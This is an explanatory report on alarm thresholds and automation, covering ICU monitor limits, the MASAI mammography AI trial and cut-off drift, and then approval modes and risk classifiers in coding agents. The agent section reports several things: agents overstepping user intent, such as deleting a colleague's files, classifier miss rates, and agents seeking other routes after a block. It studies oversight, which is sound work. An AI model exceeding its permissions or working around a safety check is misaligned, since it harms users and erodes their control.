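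Six weeks of data from one unit also provide little evidence about safety. For example, if a unit normally missed two emergencies a year and quieter monitors doubled this to four, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of seeing no missed emergency in six weeks.

A longer programme, lasting three and a half years, combined customised alarm rules, new technology and new working routines. It silenced alarms in patients' rooms while still notifying staff. Philips (2026) reports that the alarm burden fell substantially, with no change in calls for the medical emergency team or in transfers to intensive care. The longer period makes this better evidence on safety than the Boston pilot, though Philips sells patient monitors and wrote the summary itself. The programme also made several changes at once, so the result cannot be attributed to the alarm limits.

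*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit where new default settings reduced the targeted alarms by 24 per cent and nurses were trained in managing alarms. The nurses' attitudes and reported alarm fatigue did not improve. The project also tightened the limit for extra heartbeats, and alarms of that kind rose by 65 per cent, from 3,233 to 5,330. The nurses may have noticed little change because a unit with several hundred alarms a day is still noisy after losing a quarter of them.

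### Fitting the limits to one patient

Fidler, Pelter and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with *atrial fibrillation*, an irregular heart rhythm, and a resting heart rate of 130 to 140. With limits of 50 and 130, the monitor alarms almost constantly, but stays silent when treatment succeeds and the rate drops to 90. Setting the limits at 100 and 150 instead stops most of the needless alarms. An alarm at the lower limit then means that the treatment has worked, and one at the upper limit means that the patient is getting worse.

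When a nurse fits alarm limits to a patient's normal heart rate, false alarms and missed events can both fall, which moving a threshold cannot normally achieve. The nurse's knowledge of the patient adds information, as a better sensor would. Fitted limits should therefore do more good than a wider default for everyone.

The evidence for adjusting alarm limits is weaker than the argument for it. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, cites work by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15 per cent reduced needless alarms by up to 43 per cent. The review advises caution about such findings, and 43 per cent is the best result rather than the usual one. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* reports that care providers rated their workload lower with limits fitted to patients' conditions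 than with the manufacturer's defaults.

Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017) analysed 23,624 heart-rate alarms in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*. Staff had adjusted the limits for only 51 per cent of the patients who had such alarms, and the first adjustment came after a median of 17.9 hours. Adjusting the limits did not reduce the number of alarms (p = 0.57).

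The small size of the adjustments may explain this. The median change was 5 beats a minute at the upper limit and 1 at the lower, whereas 15 per cent of an upper limit of 120 would be 18 beats. Raising the limit from 120 to 125 does little for a patient whose heart rate hovers around 125. Fidler and colleagues' study was also retrospective, and staff presumably adjusted limits for the patients who were alarming most, so a lack of improvement in those patients doesn't prove that adjustment is useless.

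Software called an *alarm advisor* can prompt nurses to act sooner. When a nurse repeatedly silences alarms for the same vital sign, it displays a message suggesting a closer look at the limit. According to *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, the advisor never changes the limit itself. More than half of the nurses who used one viewed it positively. Just as an operator decides whether to accept automation that a computer suggests, the nurse decides whether to change the limit and remains responsible for a choice that might hide an emergency.

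A limit that software sets by itself would be a fully adaptive threshold, but solid evidence of one at the bedside is hard to find. *Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making in Pediatric Monitoring* (2025) applies machine learning to a related problem, identifying which patterns of alarms signal critical illness in children. The ordinary limits still trigger the alarms, and the software analyses them in combination. If this works, it could be safer than moving the limits, because every crossing remains on record. But a child who deteriorates without crossing a limit produces no alarm pattern for the software to learn from.

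### Why nurses leave the limits alone

In *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, six nurses in a German intensive care unit said they adjusted alarm limits regularly, though they also had trouble with the monitor's advanced functions. Six interviews are too few to contradict the records of Fidler and colleagues, and a nurse who adjusts limits for half of their patients could still say they do so regularly.

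For premature babies on extra oxygen, too little oxygen is an immediate danger, while too much can damage the eyes over weeks. *Compliance in oxygen saturation targeting in preterm infants* reviews one hospital record in which the lower alarm limit was correct for 91 per cent of the monitored time and the upper limit for 23 per cent. It also reviews a comparison of babies in a clinical trial of oxygen targets with babies who were not in the trial.

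| Share of time with the correct limit | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Babies in the trial | 94% | 80% |
| Babies outside the trial | 87% | 29% |

Similar nurses with the same equipment could evidently keep the upper alarm limit set correctly most of the time when a trial required it. Nurses outside the trial probably saw the upper alarm as a nuisance, because a baby with too much oxygen looks well and any harm appears long after the shift. Meyer and Sheridan's doubts about users setting their own thresholds apply here too.

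Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. In a survey cited in the same review, 63 per cent of nurses knew that their unit had guidelines for oxygen levels, and 57 per cent of those, or about 36 per cent of all the nurses, could state the target correctly.

Rules can also make alarm limits harder to adjust. Guidance for monitoring staff from HealthTrust, a US healthcare staffing company, permits limits outside the default only on the order of a licensed practitioner. This guards against careless changes, but staff must also call a practitioner to make sensible ones. Without such a rule, a tired nurse can make the alarm useless. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that researchers saw nurses in a children's high-dependency unit set limits to extreme values or switch alarms off to stop the beeping. The nurses had struggled to tell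 false alarms from real ones. The staff at Guam dealt with nuisance alarms in the same way.

### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and most second readings add nothing because only about one woman in 200 has a cancer that the radiologists find. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to need it.

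*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 per cent that scored 10. The system therefore changes who does the work case by case, based on its own score. This resembles the referral policies that decision theorists have developed, except that MASAI's cut-off stayed the same however busy the radiologists were.

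The software also gave alerts by circling suspicious areas in examinations with scores of 8 to 10 and rating each area from 1 to 98. Radiologists were supposed to read the images without these marks and switch them on at the end. This order should reduce the misses in unmarked areas that Zheng and colleagues found.

The table combines Hernström and colleagues' figures with the final results on *interval cancers* from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening failed to find and that appear between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

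| Measure | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
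| Share of women without cancer not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers (p = 0.0021), with almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists and software together were better at telling cancer from non-cancer, with a d-prime of about 3.0 compared with 2.8. In the earlier study of 19 radiologists, marks on mammograms had only made them more willing to suspect cancer.

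The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would raise the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This meets the target but doesn't establish that AI support reduces the rate.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so unless the difference was due to chance, the control group probably still had dozens undiscovered. Some will appear at a later screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others might never cause harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues are encouraged that the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, and that screening with AI did not find more of the slowest-growing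 kind of early cancer.

The advantage also seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Given the final figures, the AI group must have had about 60 per cent more detected cancers than the control group among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. The increase could also be due to chance, because there were so few cancers in the last part of the trial.

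### What the trial cannot separate

Every woman in the AI group had both the new division of labour and the marks, so the trial measures only their combined effect. Radiologists could also see the risk score before they began to read, which Hernström and colleagues intended to make them more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less suspicious of low-risk ones. In effect, the software moved the radiologist's threshold from case to case. Radiologists were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women.

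The new division of labour must have reduced the number of readings, because the marks can't have done so. The extra detection probably came from the marks, the visible scores or the instruction, since removing a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers by itself. We can't tell from the trial which of these was responsible.

Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish programme that kept two readers for everyone and gave them AI support. Detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 6.2 to 6.6 per cent. This suggests that alerts and scores can help find more cancers without changing who reads the mammograms, but the comparison was with women screened earlier, not with a randomised group. In the studies they cite from Sweden and Hungary, which added AI to a single reader, detection rose by only 4 to 5 per cent compared with double reading. One of these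 studies showed radiologists the AI's findings only at a later meeting about flagged cases, which may be too late to help with a cancer that the first reader has overlooked. The programmes also differed, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

A trial could separate the main effects by comparing four groups: double reading as usual, double reading with marks and scores, AI-based allocation without marks and scores, and AI-based allocation with them. It would need far more women than MASAI, because each comparison would have to detect a smaller difference. Screening programmes that mainly want to save radiologists' time have little reason to pay for such a trial. A programme that had enough radiologists and wanted the extra detection would have good reason to pay for one, because it might detect even more cancers by keeping both readers.

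### When the same cut-off means something else

MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one version of Transpara. A risk score depends on the image as well as the breast, and machines from different manufacturers process images differently. A cut-off that works well on one machine can therefore be much too strict on another.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, measured this with 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three machines. A commercial program scored each mammogram from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the program alone had decided which mammograms to flag, first with the best single cut-off for all three machines and then with the best cut-off for each machine.

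| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single cut-off** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Mammograms flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| **Best cut-off for each machine** | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Mammograms flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers flagged | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the single cut-off, the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine. Separate cut-offs reduced this to 8, still about a quarter, and lowered the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6 to 12.7 per cent. An executive of the software company said that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the program may be worse at reading Philips images. Changing the cut-off cannot make the program better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without, and Blum and colleagues suggest that screening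 programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

The exact cut-offs are less certain than the pattern, because only 130 women had cancer and Blum and colleagues chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms. Their rule maximised the sum of two rates, the share of women with cancer who were flagged and the share of healthy women who were not, without considering how bad each kind of error is. There were about 173 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so the rule gives the best cut-offs only if missing a cancer is about 173 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman.

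A software update can change an AI program's results, just as a new machine can. In the Grampian region of Scotland, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI program would have recalled, although the program had not changed. Its original cut-off was already unsuitable before the upgrade. With that cut-off, the program would have recalled 48 per cent of women over the whole period. With new cut-offs that the manufacturer calculated for each software version, it would have recalled 13 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a human reader.

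Updating the AI also changes the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an older version of one program gave its top score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under a rule like MASAI's, this apparent improvement would also change which women get a second reader.

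Tests on stored images don't reveal all of these problems. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the British National Health Service. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring. A programme could track the weekly share of women flagged on each machine, which would show a jump like the Scottish one long before anyone could count missed cancers.

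### Who may move the cut-off

A hospital can choose among the settings that an approved product offers. For example, an earlier version of Transpara let users preset the score at which marks appeared, with 60 as the default (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*). Any other change to the product is the manufacturer's responsibility and may need a regulator's permission.

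The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to its *intended use*, the purpose for which the FDA allowed it on the market. Moving a built-in cut-off can meet the first condition, since it changes how many cancers the software flags. But since 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

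FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans requires a device to keep its intended use. The guidance has no separate rules for thresholds and autonomy, but this requirement affects them differently. A manufacturer could plan to recalibrate a cut-off for new mammography machines. Letting software that assists radiologists clear some scans by itself would normally change its intended use, so the manufacturer would have to apply again.

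This distinction does not cover everything that changed in MASAI. The rule that only a score of 10 gets a second reader was part of the trial's reading procedure, not the software. A screening programme that lowered this cut-off from 10 to 9 would double-read about twice as many women without changing the software.

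## Approval settings in AI agents

A *coding agent* is a program, built on a language model, that edits files and runs commands on a computer to complete a task the user has described. A programmer can let a coding agent do more by pressing two keys, whereas a manufacturer usually needs a regulator's permission before its screening software can do more of a radiologist's work. Some commands do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so coding agents pause for the user's approval before certain actions.

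Users can choose how much the agent does before it asks for approval, which makes the level of automation adaptable. They can also have an automatic risk check stop actions that cross its alerting threshold.

### How much the agent does before asking

Feng and colleagues classify agents by what remains for the user to do. Their *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role:

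1. **Operator.** The user directs every action.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only if it fails or is about to do something risky.
5. **Observer.** The user can only watch and press an emergency stop.

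*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for rating the agents that organisations build in-house, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried the levels in the pilot of a survey of developers. Participants found them slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

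Products fit the scheme only roughly. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and proposes a plan, but edits nothing |
| Manual | Reads files, but asks before most edits, commands and network connections |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands in the working folder |
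| Auto | Takes most actions, after a second model has checked the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Takes only actions that need no approval or that the user has approved in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Does almost everything, without a check |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in the company's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask the user. In the usual combination, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before it changes files elsewhere or uses the network.

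Users of both agents can change these settings during a session. Administrators can switch off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation. They can also restrict which sandboxes Codex may use, as OpenAI does with its own staff.

Claude Code also lowers the level of automation by itself, but only when the risk check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode then pauses, and the agent goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves an action. Users cannot change either limit. General Electric's reactor control system also hands work back when something goes wrong, but unlike a disturbed reactor, a coding agent can usually wait for its user.

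### How the risk check decides

In manual mode, fixed rules set the threshold. A user can add rules that allow a particular command, forbid it, or require approval for it every time. In auto mode, a second language model, the *classifier*, decides whether to allow most actions that these rules don't settle. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way. Auto mode both adds a threshold and raises the level of automation, because the person no longer judges most of the risky actions.

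Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

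| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage works partly like a higher threshold, since it reduces false alarms but increases misses. But the first two columns correspond to a d-prime of about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for both stages together, so the reasoning also improves discrimination. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

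If, hypothetically, one action in a thousand were dangerous, only about one in six of the classifier's blocks would be correct. A person might soon ignore an alarm that was wrong so often. But after a needless block, the agent usually just has to try again, so the designers can set a lower threshold than they could if every block interrupted the user.

Codex has a similar option, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in which a second agent judges most requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's own tests of it in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The second agent approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved, a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent if the users were right. It missed about 10 per cent of artificial cases in which the first agent overstepped. Each company tested its own product on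 different actions, so the figures cannot be used to tell which check is better.

Organisations can set which outside services Claude Code's classifier trusts, and can replace part of the policy that Codex's reviewer follows. Users can adjust the threshold by talking to the agent. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any changes, the classifier blocks attempts to publish them until the user lifts the ban, although the instruction can be lost in a long session.

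### Rules that nobody stated

The classifier's mistakes about consent suggest it will do worse when a request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tests this with 128 tasks that are deliberately unclear about how far the agent may go. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses the same tasks to compare the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it tried to delete a colleague's and the check allowed it.

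Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that went too far | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Missed, rule stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
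| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, rule stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell because the added sentence supplied information the check had lacked. A nurse does something similar when fitting alarm limits to one patient. A stronger model did not reliably help. The results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key they also used to label the actions. A real user would have to think of the rule beforehand.

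### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would also approve 97 per cent if that many were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes. In 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permission requests.

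People's accounts of their own habits also differ. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70 per cent of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permissions. But in Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from the figure for the others.

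Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default.

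Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision, because someone who has switched approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while someone who approves each step can refuse. Users who disliked the agent may also have given it up early, so the comparison may be between different kinds of people.

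The agent can also lower its level of automation by asking a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its uncertainty thus acts as a trigger for lowering automation, though Anthropic warns that the agent may ask at the wrong moments. Auto mode weakens this trigger by encouraging the agent to keep working without asking.

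### When the agent asks less often

OpenAI's sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of them and denies seven. In the seven denied cases, the agent finds a safer way four times and turns to the user three times.

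Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to more harm. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show the overall rate of harm in either mode.

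Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Testers caught six commands that the classifier missed, so having both check every command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

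The testers had no files of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the classifier refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Expectations may matter a great deal. In an online game about approving agents' commands, players missed only about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The players chose to take part and presumably expected threats.

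*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment comparing three ways of asking users for approval. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and participants decided on the rest. The third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

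| | Asked about everything | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model's approval requests covered all seven actions that went too far and only three others, so 70 per cent of them concerned a real problem, compared with 39 per cent when people had to approve everything. People stopped no more of the seven actions, although they usually respond more readily to alerts that are more often right. The requests contained no warning that anything was suspicious, and the session was probably too short for people to notice how often they concerned a real problem.

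People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. Interpreting this group's poor result requires some caution, because Yan assigned all later recruits to it instead of randomising them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that approved everything was significant.

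### How far the human-factors findings carry over

The decline in refusals over a session suggests that complacency also affects people who supervise agents. Reviewers become more lenient over longer periods too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they wrote fewer detailed comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was sound, but the drop in comments suggests that they also looked less closely.

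Unlike a car about to crash, an AI agent can usually wait for an answer, so the main argument for letting it act without asking is that requests use up its user's time and attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a check that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second is not necessarily safer. An operator who has time to check only some of the alarms faces the same problem. Watching an agent instead of answering its requests is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), several people supervising agents that operated websites missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

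Agents also do more varied work than most alarm systems monitor. Air traffic controllers could check conflict alerts against their radar, but a user asked to approve a script often has nothing to check the request against, and the request may not show the harmful code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request had not made the command's effects clear. Users may reject plans more often than commands partly because a plan is easier to judge.

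Users do not adjust the level of automation much to suit the work. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1 per cent. Drone operators' choices also seemed to depend partly on personality.

Errors are the hardest part of signal detection theory to apply to agents, because the theory assumes that an event either happened or didn't. That works for two aircraft coming too close, but whether an agent has gone too far depends on what its user wanted. In Yan's experiment, 88 per cent of the people who had to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as going beyond the task, but many of those people may have welcomed it. The miss rate of an agent's risk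 check therefore depends partly on how well the researchers' idea of permission matches the user's.

Stating a task's limits can prevent some of these errors before any check is needed. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the 128 tasks and reran the three agents, none proposed an action that exceeded those limits.
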